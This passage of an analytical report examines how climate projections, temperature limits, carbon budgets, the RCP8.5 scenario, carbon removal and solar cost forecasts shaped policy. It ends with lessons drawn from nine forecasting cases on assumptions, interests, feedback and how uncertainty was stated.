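A climate model calculates how much the planet warms for a given amount of *radiative forcing*, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap, in watts per square metre. A projection also depends on a guess about how much people will emit, and so how fast the forcing will grow. Suppose a model projects 2°C of warming when carbon dioxide (CO2) doubles. Doubling adds 3.7 watts, so each watt causes 0.54°C of warming. If the modellers expect another 2 watts, they project 1.1°C of warming. If people then emit less and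 the forcing grows by only 1.5 watts, the planet warms by 0.8°C. The projection is a third too high because the modellers overestimated emissions, even though the physics is right.

Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming per watt in each projection with the observed value. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations. The correction made a large difference to three well-known projections that critics had attacked for overstating warming. In the table, a skill score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the projection did no better than a forecast of no change.

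| Projection | How much faster forcing grew than in reality | Skill on temperature | Skill on warming per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen 1988, scenario A | 97% | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Hansen 1988, scenario B | 27% | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| IPCC 1990 | 55% | 0.63 | 0.86 |

James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, presented his team's climate projections to the US Senate in 1988. The team had called scenario B perhaps the most plausible of its three, and it overestimated warming by about 54%. About half of that error arose because the scenario assumed too much methane and too many industrial gases such as CFCs. The rest means the model warmed about a fifth too much per watt of radiative forcing (1.54/1.27). That is within the margin of error, but it is also what one would expect from a model that eventually warms by 4.2°C when CO2 doubles, since the IPCC's best estimate is now 3°C.

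The correction is fair to modellers, who mostly did not claim to know what people would emit. Even McKitrick (2020), an economist who criticises climate models, treats emission forecasts as external to them. But the correction is somewhat lenient, because scientists know the real forcing only roughly, and a wide range is easier to match. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concluded that this record should increase confidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". Several of the 1970s models, however, were right partly because two errors largely cancelled out. They left out the ocean's slow uptake of heat, which made them warm too fast, and every gas except CO2, which made the forcing too small.

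The physics of heat-trapping gases meets Hodges and Dewar's test for a good modeling subject because it stays constant over time, while energy use changes. Most of the 17 projections overestimated future CO2, and in some it rose twice as fast as it actually did. A government cannot correct for this in advance, so any error in the emissions forecast carries over into the temperature it plans for.

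### How 2°C became a limit

The economist William Nordhaus, who had criticised Forrester's world model, suggested a limit on warming in the mid-1970s. He noted that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years. Models could estimate how much CO2 would cause that much warming, but staying within the natural range was Nordhaus's own judgement of what people should do. In a 1977 paper he called his method of setting the limit "deeply unsatisfactory" and the results rough guesses.

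In 1990 an international advisory group proposed two limits on warming, 1°C for low risk and 2°C, beyond which the risk of grave damage would grow rapidly. Germany's Advisory Council on Global Change gave a more explicit derivation of the 2°C limit in 1995. It estimated from evidence about past climates that the warmest periods in recent geological history had been about 1.5°C warmer than the pre-industrial climate, then chose to add half a degree of tolerance.

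In 1996, European Union environment ministers adopted a 2°C limit on global warming and said that CO2 should therefore stay below 550 parts per million. That was roughly double the pre-industrial level, and the IPCC's best estimate at the time was that a doubling would eventually cause 2.5°C of warming, which is more than the ministers' limit.

By 2009 the 2°C limit was seen as more scientific than its history justified. The Copenhagen Accord, which the United States, China and other large emitters negotiated that December, referred to "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. Governments formally adopted the limit in Cancún a year later. In *Nature Geoscience* in 2016, Reto Knutti and colleagues argued that no scientific assessment had defended 2°C as a safe level, and that science alone could not do so, because what counts as safe depends on which risks people are willing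 to accept.

Knutti and colleagues are right about this, and the economics shows why. In Nordhaus's later model, which weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming, the best policy allowed about 3.5°C of warming by 2100. In 2020 Martin Hänsel and colleagues updated the model's climate science, damage estimates and treatment of future generations, and found that limits close to those in the Paris Agreement could be optimal. Part of the difference is scientific, but the rest depends on a judgment that can't be made with a climate model, about how much people today should pay to protect people in 2100.

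A temperature limit can be useful even if it doesn't mark a sharp threshold in nature. Damage rises more or less continuously with warming, which gives each government an excuse to do slightly less. A single number lets others check whether governments' combined pledges are enough to meet it.

### How 1.5°C was added

Small island states demanded a lower limit because they expected rising seas to make some of their territory uninhabitable at 2°C. In 2009 their alliance called for warming to stay well below 1.5°C, and by the end of the Copenhagen summit more than 100 countries supported a 1.5°C limit. In the Cancún agreement, countries promised them a review. The expert reviewers reported in 2015 that 2°C was not a safe level, although they acknowledged that the science on 1.5°C was less robust.

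Negotiators in Paris added 1.5°C as an aspiration and asked the IPCC to study what meeting that limit would require. The IPCC's report came out in 2018, so most of the projections for 1.5°C followed the political decision. According to these projections, the world would lose 70–90% of its warm-water coral reefs at 1.5°C and more than 99% at 2°C, and the sea would rise about 10 cm less by 2100 at 1.5°C than at 2°C.

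The report also found that in pathways with little or no overshoot of 1.5°C, CO2 emissions fell by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reached net zero around 2050. Many campaigners turned this into a claim that the world had 12 years left to prevent catastrophe. The IPCC had described a 2030 milestone on the way to one temperature target. Missing it would make warming worse, but further cuts would still be worthwhile.

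### The arithmetic of a carbon budget

Warming from CO2 is nearly proportional to the total amount people have emitted. As CO2 builds up, each extra tonne in the air traps less heat than the one before, but the land and ocean absorb a smaller share of emissions and the ocean takes up heat less effectively. These effects roughly cancel. A temperature limit therefore implies a *carbon budget*, the total CO2 that people can still emit without passing the limit.

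The IPCC's central estimate is 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, use it to calculate the budget for 1.5°C from the start of 2026:

1. Human activity had caused 1.24°C of warming on average over 2016–2025, which leaves 0.26°C.
2. Other influences, such as methane and the loss of cooling air pollution, will add about 0.10°C, which leaves 0.16°C for CO2.
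3. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, 0.16°C allows about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of the decade.
4. People emitted 213 billion tonnes in the second half of the decade, and effects such as thawing permafrost take up another 7 billion. About 140 billion tonnes remain, or 130 billion from unrounded inputs.

At 2025 emissions of 42 billion tonnes a year, that would last just over three years. But 0.45 is a central estimate, so this budget gives only a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C. For a 67% chance, the calculation has to use a ratio that the true value has a 67% chance of being below, which is about 0.53. Step 3 then gives about 300 billion tonnes, and only 80 billion remain. The budgets that Forster and colleagues publish, in billions of tonnes, show how much the choice matters:

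| Chance of staying below the limit | 1.5°C | 1.7°C | 2°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 340 | 930 | 1,800 |
| 33% | 210 | 650 | 1,310 |
| 50% | 130 | 500 | 1,050 |
| 67% | 80 | 390 | 860 |
| 83% | 30 | 300 | 690 |

Choosing a row is a value judgement, like choosing the limit. Someone who expects terrible harm above 2°C should want much better than 50% odds of staying below it. Moving from 50% to 83% shortens the time left at current emissions from 25 years to 16.

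These percentages cover only the uncertainty in the ratio. Forster and colleagues note that the budgets could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower depending on how far people cut methane and other pollutants, which is more than the whole 50% budget for 1.5°C. An error of 0.1°C in step 1 or 2 would have a similar effect. The budget for 1.5°C has fallen by about 370 billion tonnes since the IPCC's last estimate, which counted emissions from 2020. People emitted about 250 billion tonnes of that, and scientists cut the rest when they revised the estimate, mainly because they now expect cleaner air to unmask more warming.

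In November 2026, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* put the remaining budget for 1.5°C at 150 billion tonnes. Subtracting the year's emissions up to then from Forster and colleagues' figure would have left roughly 90 billion. Both figures mean that the budget is nearly gone, but they differ too much for a government to base a detailed plan on either. Errors of this size matter much less for the 2°C budget because it is larger.

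The Paris limits concern temperatures averaged over decades, so a single hot year does not settle whether the world has passed one. Observed warming exceeded 1.5°C in 2024, but Climate Change Tracker's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* puts human-caused warming that year at 1.36°C. It attributes the difference to an unusually warm North Atlantic and to El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific.

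### Carbon budgets in law and in court

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to cap the country's greenhouse gas emissions over successive five-year periods, usually setting each cap about 12 years ahead. The law calls these caps carbon budgets, but they are not shares of the global carbon budget. The original target was an 80% cut from 1990 levels by 2050. The government's advisers, the Climate Change Committee, wanted to keep expected warming close to 2°C and the chance of 4°C very low, and concluded that global emissions had to halve. They assumed that everyone would be entitled to emit about the same amount in 2050, so Britain had to make a much larger cut. Parliament raised the target to net zero in 2019, after the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming.

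Britain stayed within its first three carbon budgets, from 2008 to 2022. The financial crisis and the pandemic made that easier, but emissions had fallen to about half their 1990 level by 2023, largely because power companies stopped burning coal. Because ministers set the budgets long in advance, investors have some idea of what to expect, and a government that is falling behind has to explain itself before the deadline.

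In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court used an IPCC range when it upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The 25% figure was the bottom of the range, which the IPCC had published in 2007 for rich countries, and it depended on assumptions about how rich and poor countries should divide the cuts.

In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court considered an estimate that the country could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2020 onwards. The government's environmental advisers had chosen to base it on a 67% chance of limiting warming to 1.75°C, and had given Germany 1.1% of the global carbon budget, equal to its share of the world's population. Germany produced about 2% of the world's emissions, so a share based on emissions would have been nearly twice as large. The judges recognised that the estimate was uncertain, but ruled that the emissions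 allowed under the existing law would use up so much of the budget by 2030 that people would be forced to make drastic cuts afterwards. Parliament then brought forward its target for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2024 that Switzerland had violated its citizens' rights, partly because it had not quantified its emission limits through a carbon budget or some other method. In a 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice treated 1.5°C, the limit small island states had demanded, as the main temperature goal of the Paris Agreement and a standard for judging states' obligations to each other.

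### RCP8.5 as "business as usual"

Researchers developed RCP8.5 in 2011 as one of four emission paths for climate models. They meant it as a "very high baseline emission scenario", with warming of nearly 5°C by 2100, according to Eos' *Why the IPCC Seems Poised to Eliminate Its Most Extreme Emissions Scenario*. In the scenario, as King (2026) describes it in *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*, nations make no effort to cut emissions and burn far more fossil fuel. Coal use grows roughly fivefold.

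An extreme scenario such as RCP8.5 has legitimate uses. Strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation in a simulation, and an engineer may want to know whether a sea wall would survive an extreme case. But many researchers called RCP8.5 "business as usual", which turned it into a forecast of what would happen without climate policy. In a 2015 study, Marshall Burke and colleagues estimated that "unmitigated warming" would reduce average global income by about 23% by 2100. They used warming from RCP8.5, so the figure described an extreme path, but readers could easily take it for the expected cost of doing nothing.

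Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario in 2020 by showing that its total CO2 emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the actual total. This match was weak evidence about the rest of the century, because the four scenarios differed little in their early years. That same year, Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that researchers should stop presenting the scenario as the likely result of current policies.

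Pielke, a political scientist and long-standing critic, says in *Fool Us Once* (2026) that the misuse grew because nobody corrected the early missteps. That is unfair to the scientists who objected, but many of their colleagues kept using the label for years afterwards.

In 2026 Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues published the seven scenarios that will inform the IPCC's next assessment. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group, quotes them in its critique *RCP8.5* as saying that cheaper renewables, new climate policies and recent emission trends had made the old scenario implausible. Pielke puts total emissions at 7,380 billion tonnes in RCP8.5's successor and 3,438 billion in the new high scenario. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, the difference amounts to about 1.8°C of warming.

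Climate action accounts for only part of the drop in expected warming from RCP8.5, so RCP8.5 was not simply a self-defeating forecast. Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5* points out that RCP8.5 was near the top of the range of paths without climate policy. The average of that range gave about 3.5°C of warming by 2100. Progress on policy and technology has reduced expected warming by about 0.7°C from that average. Using RCP8.5 as the baseline instead would put the reduction at 1.7°C.

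### The dispute in Washington

President Trump made the use of RCP8.5 a matter of federal science policy in May 2025. In an executive order quoted in Carbon Brief's *Factcheck*, he criticised government agencies for using the scenario even though scientists had warned that "presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome is misleading". He was right about that. Project 2025, a conservative policy plan for Trump's second term, had already called for the Environmental Protection Agency to stop using such scenarios.

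In May 2026 Trump drew a much broader conclusion, writing that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC had not proposed the new scenarios, and Yandell (2026) explains in *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* that the revision was scheduled and partly reflected the world's progress away from fossil fuels. After the COP31 climate talks failed that autumn, Trump claimed that a UN group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier climate science. Yandell (2026) reports in *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'* that this did not happen.

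Dropping RCP8.5 corrects a guess about society's future emissions. It does not change the estimate of how much the planet warms for each tonne of CO2, which has a better record than the emissions scenarios.

In August 2026 the administration proposed removing most references to RCP8.5 and its successor from the Fifth National Climate Assessment, which federal agencies use in planning. In *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*, the climate scientist Dessler (2026) called this a serious mistake and part of a wider campaign to weaken the assessment. Pielke, by contrast, worries that scientists will use the new high scenario to bring RCP8.5 back into the debate.

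Severe warming could occur even with lower emissions than RCP8.5's. The new high scenario would add about 1.5°C to the warming so far at the central ratio of 0.45, but about 2.2°C at 0.63, the top of the IPCC's likely range. Readers of the assessment would therefore lose useful information if the government deleted every result for a very hot world. The authors could instead label those results by the amount of warming and state that the original emission path is no longer plausible.

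Both sides agree that scenarios are not forecasts. The Rutgers Climate and Energy Institute's *Why Scientists Retired the Dire Climate Scenario Used for Over a Decade* reports climate scientist Robert Kopp's view that exploratory and predictive scenarios are both valuable, but for answering different questions. Policymakers need both, but scientists have mostly given them exploratory scenarios without probabilities. Readers who wanted to know the most likely future had to pick a scenario themselves, and the one called "business as usual" sounded the most likely.

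### Removing carbon dioxide later

Scenarios for meeting the limits have often been too optimistic. If emissions exceed the budget, people can in principle return to it by removing CO2 from the air, for instance by growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the CO2. In 2015 the climate scientist Kevin Anderson found that 344 of the 400 IPCC scenarios with at least a 50% chance of staying below 2°C assumed large-scale use of removal technology that companies had barely tested.

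The models' scenarios included carbon removal partly because the models calculate the cheapest way to meet a target and discount future costs, often by about 5% a year. At that rate, removing a tonne for $200 in 55 years counts as about $14 today ($200/1.05⁵⁵), which is cheaper than spending $50 now to avoid emitting it. Waiting makes sense only if the removal happens. If it doesn't, people in 2080 will live with the warming and still have to pay to remove the carbon.

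The dependence has grown as governments have delayed. According to a UN Environment Programme (UNEP) summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C of warming by more than 0.1°C. The lowest scenario still available gives a 66% chance of keeping peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. It would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 over the century.

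Based on the budget ratio, removing that much would lower the temperature by only about 0.14°C. The apparent fall from the peak to 1.5°C is larger, partly because UNEP gives the two temperatures at different probabilities. Forster and colleagues also warn that if the overshoot is large, removing a tonne may not fully undo the effect of emitting one.

According to the Global Carbon Project, new removal methods offset less than 30 minutes of the world's fossil emissions each year, or about 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Removing 320 billion tonnes by 2100 would take an average of more than 4 billion tonnes a year, about 2,000 times as much. New forests already remove nearly 2 billion tonnes a year, but people release about twice that by clearing forests permanently. Some removal will be necessary to offset emissions that nobody can eliminate. Relying on this much removal is risky, and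 a government that does so should set deadlines for the industry's growth and replace any shortfall with other emissions cuts.

### The forecasts that missed solar power

The same kinds of model greatly underestimated how fast the cost of solar power would fall. Rupert Way and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of the annual decline between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6%, and none reached 6%. The cost fell by 15% a year. Over ten years, a 2.6% annual decline lowers the cost by 23%, and a 15% decline lowers it by 80%.

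The IEA made a similar error about quantities. Through most of the 2010s, its main scenario projected roughly flat annual solar installations, while actual installations rose from about 17 GW in 2010 to more than 100 GW in 2019. The agency argues that these scenarios showed the effect of existing policies and that governments later adopted stronger ones. That explains some of the gap, but after several misses in the same direction, the agency had good reason to revise its cost assumptions.

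For solar panels, extrapolating the trend would have worked much better than relying on the experts. The cost of panels had been falling by about 10% a year for decades. Manufacturers make panels by the million and learn from each batch, and their costs had fallen by roughly 20% each time total production doubled. Nothing in the 2010s suggested that this decline was about to stop. The utilities of the 1970s, by contrast, kept extrapolating after the price of electricity had changed direction.

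The error also made the other two worse. A model that overestimates the cost of solar power projects more coal use if it assumes no climate policy, as in RCP8.5, and more CO2 removal if it assumes a strict one. Such a model also makes every temperature limit look more expensive to meet than it is, which may have discouraged governments from acting sooner.

### Whether the targets changed emissions

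Projections of warming under the policies governments have in place are the best evidence that the targets helped. When governments met in Paris, Climate Action Tracker, a group of research institutes, projected 3.6°C of warming by 2100 under such policies. UNEP makes its own estimate each year.

| Year of projection | Climate Action Tracker | UNEP |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.6°C | |
| 2024 | 2.7°C | 3.1°C |
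| 2025 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.7°C | 2.8°C |

The recent figures come from Beament's *World goes over climate cliff* (2026), UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) and Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026). Nearly all the improvement in the first series came before 2022. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) describes progress since then as essentially stalled.

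Total CO2 emissions grew by an average of 0.3% a year over 2016–2025, down from 1.7% in the decade before, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). If the earlier rate had continued, emissions in 2025 would have been about 15% higher. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset around two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause.

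It is much harder to show that the limits caused this. The earlier decade included the fastest part of China's construction boom, which would have slowed anyway. Germany began its large solar subsidies in 2000, before countries had agreed on any temperature limit, and China built up its solar industry for commercial as well as environmental reasons. Half of the emissions that renewables and electric vehicles now avoid are in China. A pandemic and a war in the Gulf have also reduced fuel use.

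The projections are also imperfect measures of progress. Analysts who underestimated solar power in 2015 would have projected too much warming, so part of the fall from 3.6°C corrects their error rather than reflecting later government action. Changes in method account for 0.1°C of the 0.3°C fall in UNEP's figure between 2024 and 2025. All of these projections run to 2100, so they depend on assumptions about policy long after 2035, when the current round of pledges ends.

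Pledges are also a poor guide because governments can miss them. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that countries' current pledges would cut emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035 even if every government kept them. The lowest remaining path back to 1.5°C requires a 45% cut.

The targets probably helped. They gave governments a reason to set net-zero dates, courts a standard to apply, and investors some confidence that demand for clean energy would last. An effect of a few tenths of a degree is plausible, but the evidence cannot separate it from the effect of cheaper technology, which earlier climate policies had helped bring about.

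UNEP has also changed how it measures the remaining shortfall. Its 2025 report compared pledges with a 1.5°C path on which cuts had begun in 2020, and by that standard the gap in 2035 would now be 25 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. The 2026 report uses a path that starts in 2025 and allows more warming before the temperature comes back down, which makes the gap 16 billion tonnes. The new path is more realistic because cuts can no longer begin in 2020, but the 9-billion-tonne difference comes from the change of path rather than from any cut in emissions.

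## When forecasts helped and when they misled

Some of the forecasts in the nine cases saved money or lives, others helped justify great harm, and the effects of several are still disputed. The table compares how forecasters got their numbers, how the numbers went wrong, and who suffered from the errors.

| Case | Method | Direction of error | Speed of feedback | Could people undo the measure? | Who bore the cost of error | Better rival at the time? |
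|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US power plants | Trend extrapolation | Demand far too high | Yearly | Only by abandoning part-built plants | Mostly ratepayers and taxpayers | Yes, by the late 1970s |
| Washington reactors | Sum of utilities' trend forecasts | Demand far too high | Yearly | Only by abandoning part-built plants | Bonneville's customers and bondholders | Yes, from 1976 |
| Oil scarcity | Curve fitted to an assumed total; CIA estimates | Date of 1970 US peak right, later supply far too low | Years to decades | Stockpiles yes, synthetic fuel plants no | Taxpayers | Partly, by 1979 |
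| Famine in India | Judgement and extrapolation | Deaths far too high | Every harvest | Food aid yes, sterilization mostly no | Poor Indians | Yes, harvest reports from 1966 |
| Births in China | Age-structure model with fixed fertility | Population far too high | Yearly for births, decades for population | No | Women and families | A milder plan, but without comparable projections |
| Swine flu | Expert judgement | Danger overstated to the president | Weeks to months | Stored vaccine yes, injections no | Taxpayers and several hundred patients | Yes, the advisers' own odds |
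| First COVID-19 lockdowns | Mechanistic model | Main figure untestable, closest scenario too low | Weeks | Yes, but not the losses meanwhile | Patients, and people who lost income | No clearly better one |
| Later COVID-19 waves | Mechanistic scenarios, short-term ensembles | Omicron peak too high, next few weeks better | Days to weeks | Yes | Few people in England, where ministers did not tighten the rules | Partly, South African data |
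| Climate | Physical models fed with emission scenarios | Warming per watt about right, emissions often too high, solar power too low | Decades | Policies yes, past emissions hardly | Future generations and today's energy users | For solar costs, yes |

Forecasts brought the clearest improvements at the local level. California's energy commission spared customers from paying for about eight large power plants, and Seattle declined to join two WPPSS reactor projects that were never finished. Climate models have given the world decades of warning, but governments have been slow to use it. Forecasts did the clearest harm in Washington State and China, where officials chose larger or harsher measures than less alarming forecasts would have supported.

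### Assumptions behind the numbers

Forecasts were most accurate when a stable mechanism linked them to things that had already happened. The physics of heat-trapping gases does not change, and most people who will enter hospital in the next week of an epidemic have already caught the virus. Getting the physics right does not make the rest of a forecast accurate, though. According to MIRI's review of long-range predictions, the chemist Svante Arrhenius worked out an equation over a century ago for carbon dioxide's effect on temperature that scientists still use. But he badly underestimated how fast emissions would grow and expected warming to benefit humanity.

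China's population projections also had a stable mechanism, since everyone who survives a year becomes a year older. They reached four billion because Song assumed fertility would stay at a rate that was already out of date. By contrast, the cost of solar panels fell along a reliable trend, although nobody could derive the rate of decline from physics. A stable mechanism helps, but the assumptions fed into it can matter more.

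*Forecasting* (Ascher, 1978) examined fifty years of expert forecasts of national trends in population, economics, energy, transport and technology. Its main finding was also that accuracy depended mostly on a few core assumptions, and that when these were wrong, a more sophisticated technique made little difference. Forecasters often kept an assumption after it was out of date, a habit Ascher called *assumption drag*. The utilities' nine consecutive cuts look like an example, as does the Chinese government's long reliance on a fertility estimate that surveys contradicted.

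Wrong assumptions seem to explain part of the error in modern economic forecasts. Engelke, Heinisch and Schult (2019) collected annual forecasts of German national output along with their underlying assumptions. More than 75% of the squared forecast errors moved together with the squared errors in the assumptions. But removing every assumption error would have cut the typical forecast error by only about a quarter, from 1.52% to 1.13%. The two results can differ because turbulent years make both output and the assumptions harder to predict, so their errors can grow together without one causing the other. Heinisch, Scaramella and Schult (2025) found in *Assumption Errors and Forecast Accuracy* that standard regressions understate the influence of the assumptions, especially those about world trade.

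The most damaging assumption in the nine cases was that people would not respond to changing conditions. Utilities ignored customers' reaction to higher prices, the famine forecasters underestimated how farmers and governments would respond, and Song's model left out the effect of income on family size. In a direct test of this assumption, analysts added innovation and substitution to the model in *The Limits to Growth*, and Craig and colleagues report that it no longer tended to predict collapse. Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, adds that such models commonly leave out governments' responses, which change the trends that later governments face.

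Forecasts that leave out how people will respond usually make the future look worse than it turns out, but this omission does not explain every error. The 1976 swine flu virus did not spread beyond Fort Dix, for reasons unrelated to anyone's reaction to a forecast. Imperial's first COVID-19 model left out voluntary caution, yet the scenario closest to what happened projected too few deaths.

### Interests and rivals

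Several of the worst overestimates came from organisations that stood to gain from growth. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to sell reactors, and utilities wanted to build them. When utilities stopped wanting large plants in the 1980s, their forecasts became too low. Errors that change direction with the forecaster's interests are better evidence of bias than a single high forecast.

But forecasters can make large errors without having a stake in the result. Imperial's team had nothing to gain from a high death toll, and Ehrlich seems to have sincerely expected famine. Forecasters who do have a stake may also predict something inconvenient, as Hubbert did when he predicted that American oil production would decline while he worked for an oil company.

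Most of the cases also had a credible rival forecast or plan, so having one was not enough to change a decision. Rival forecasts and plans made a difference when somebody could force the original forecasters to respond to them. A lawsuit produced Seattle's independent study, a 1974 law gave California's commission its own forecast, and public hearings exposed the weak case for Wisconsin's reactor. Alexander asked a good question about swine flu, but nobody at the meeting had to answer it. At the Chengdu symposium, Song's opponents could speak but had no competing projections.

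Agreement among forecasters can be misleading too. Ascher (2005) warns that forecasters often share the same outlook, methods and data, so similar results do not show that a forecast is reliable. In the Northwest, many utilities just repeated Bonneville's figures.

Martin Greenberger and colleagues reviewed 14 major American energy studies from 1972 to 1982 and found nine of them highly controversial and politicised. They also surveyed energy specialists, who graded the studies for analytical quality, influence and media attention. The specialists were split on Lovins, and their verdicts reflected their prior views. Craig and colleagues, who reproduce the grades for 12 studies, report little correlation between quality and influence.

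The overall result combines opposite patterns from two groups of specialists. Scoring each A as 4 and each E as 0 gives a correlation between quality and influence of about +0.7 among those who favoured conservation and about −0.5 among those who favoured growth and nuclear power. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation and −1 is a perfect reversal.) The most influential studies mostly argued for conservation, so each group probably judged quality partly by whether it liked the conclusion. The correlations between attention and influence were positive in both groups, at about 0.8 and 0.6. Twelve studies are too few for precise figures, and the specialists graded influence by impression.

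The grades also help explain the Synthetic Fuels Corporation. The two 1979 studies that questioned whether the world was running out of energy earned some of the highest marks for quality but mostly Ds and Es for influence. Their recency alone doesn't explain the low influence grades, since another 1979 study, by Robert Stobaugh and Daniel Yergin, received an A for influence from both groups.

A study sponsored by the Ford Foundation and run by the MITRE Corporation attracted little media attention but still influenced policy, because some of its participants took important jobs in the Carter administration and carried out its main recommendations.

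### Feedback and commitment in stages

Sarewitz and Pielke (1999), in *Prediction in science and policy*, distinguish short-term forecasts of specific events from long-range predictions of complex systems. Forecasts of floods and hurricanes have helped emergency managers, but predictions about acid rain, energy use or buried nuclear waste have rarely settled a policy dispute. They raise six concerns about prediction, including that what officials care about may be unpredictable on a useful timescale, that interested parties can manipulate a model, and that scientific progress may not bring political agreement.

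Sarewitz and Pielke also argue that officials may not need a prediction. Nobody can predict when an earthquake will strike, but engineers can strengthen buildings and planners can keep people away from the most dangerous ground. A promise of better predictions can delay action, because politicians can fund research instead of making an unpopular choice. Congress gave the US climate research program more than $13 billion through 1998, while Sarewitz and Pielke thought significant emission cuts were already feasible.

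The COVID-19 forecasts fit their distinction well. Forecasts of deaths a few weeks ahead were mostly more accurate than a baseline that assumed no change, while the scenarios for Omicron's peak were far too high. Climate fits less well, because long-range projections have not ended the argument over climate policy, but since 1999 they have supported national emission caps and court rulings. A forecast can be useful without producing agreement if a law or court gives it a defined role.

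Fast feedback helps only if it changes both the forecast and the plan. Utilities saw new demand figures every year but had already committed to plants that took a decade to build. Committing in stages therefore limited the damage more reliably than forecast accuracy did. American officials deliberately split the 2009 flu vaccine decision into stages, while the Synthetic Fuels Corporation's losses were limited by its slow start, which was partly luck.

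Acting in stages works badly when harm grows faster than people can respond, as COVID-19 infections did in March 2020. Climate change poses a slower version of the same problem, because carbon dioxide accumulates while governments wait. Governments can adjust a carbon price or a subsidy in steps, but removing carbon dioxide already in the air is expensive.

### How much uncertainty to state

During the first COVID-19 wave, 22 researchers, including Saltelli, Bammer, Sarewitz and Pielke, published a manifesto on modelling in *Nature*, *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (2020). They ask modellers to test all their uncertain assumptions together, avoid needless complexity, disclose the values behind their choices, beware of numbers that crowd out other considerations, and admit ignorance. Their example of good practice is weather forecasting, where forecasters have tested millions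 of predictions and users know how to allow for error.

One of their examples is Imperial's projection of 510,000 deaths. They say its two significant digits suggest too much confidence, because the modellers' own limited analysis, which varied a single parameter, gave a range of 410,000 to 550,000. Varying only the fatality ratio across Imperial's 95% range strengthens the criticism, since it would give roughly 230,000 to 790,000 deaths. But even the bottom of that wider range implies far more patients than British hospitals could treat, so publishing the range would probably not have changed the decision.

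The case against complex models is also fairly good. The US Department of Energy's model of the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site had 286 sub-models, yet estimates of how long water would take to reach the waste varied a thousandfold. Craig and colleagues describe how the researcher Will Keepin used a hand calculator and a few of the input assumptions from a multimillion-dollar global energy study to reproduce its results almost exactly. Extra detail still helps when it captures something that is about to change, as did the genetic data on a new variant that Australian COVID-19 forecasters used in 2022.

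The cases give the manifesto less support on admitting ignorance. It praises the American official Anthony Fauci for telling a politician that no number answered his question. In 1976 a health official gave much the same answer about swine flu, and Mathews concluded that an "unknown" risk was a reason to act. SPI-M-O's hundredfold range for hospital admissions in July 2021 was honest but of little use to planners. In both cases, a rough probability with its reasons would have helped more, as long as the experts revised it when evidence arrived.

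Saltelli later said the manifesto had drawn less criticism than expected, according to UOC's *How to build more useful mathematical models for society* (2020). The best counterargument is Chris Whitty's view, quoted in *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK*, that a paper that is 80% right before a decision is worth ten that are 95% right afterwards, provided its limitations are clear. That condition is close to the manifesto's recommendations, so the disagreement is over how much checking is possible in an emergency.

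The manifesto has not yet produced a common standard. Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025) found in *How does policy modelling work in practice* that there was still no international guidance on how modelled evidence should inform policy in a major health crisis.

### Whether famous failures are typical

The nine cases in this comparison can't show how often forecasts fail, because people remember spectacular failures. They rarely write histories of successes, such as a utility that forecast demand correctly and built the right number of plants.

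The records needed to calculate a failure rate are often missing. Koomey, Craig and colleagues (2003), in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling*, complain that forecasters rarely review their old work. Ascher (2005) considers long time horizons the biggest obstacle to eliminating poor environmental forecasting methods. A reputation for failure can also be undeserved. MIRI's reviewer concluded that both critics and defenders of *The Limits to Growth* had seriously misrepresented it.

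Success rates vary widely among the forecast series that researchers have scored. Most of the early climate projections matched observed temperatures, but only a third of the Swedish COVID-19 scenarios resembled what happened, and none of the solar projections came close to the actual fall in costs. These studies define success differently, so an average would be meaningless. Even so, they show that success depends too much on the subject and time horizon for one failure rate to apply to forecasting in general.

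Selection also makes overestimates of danger look more common than they are. A forecast that exaggerates a danger can lead to an unnecessary power station or vaccination campaign, which historians can study, but one that misses a danger often leads to no measure at all, so it is less likely to appear in a collection of forecasts that steered policy. The many overestimates in the table are therefore weak evidence that forecasters generally exaggerate. Underestimates can be just as large, as with the low estimates of solar power and the early forecast of 60,000 American COVID-19 deaths.

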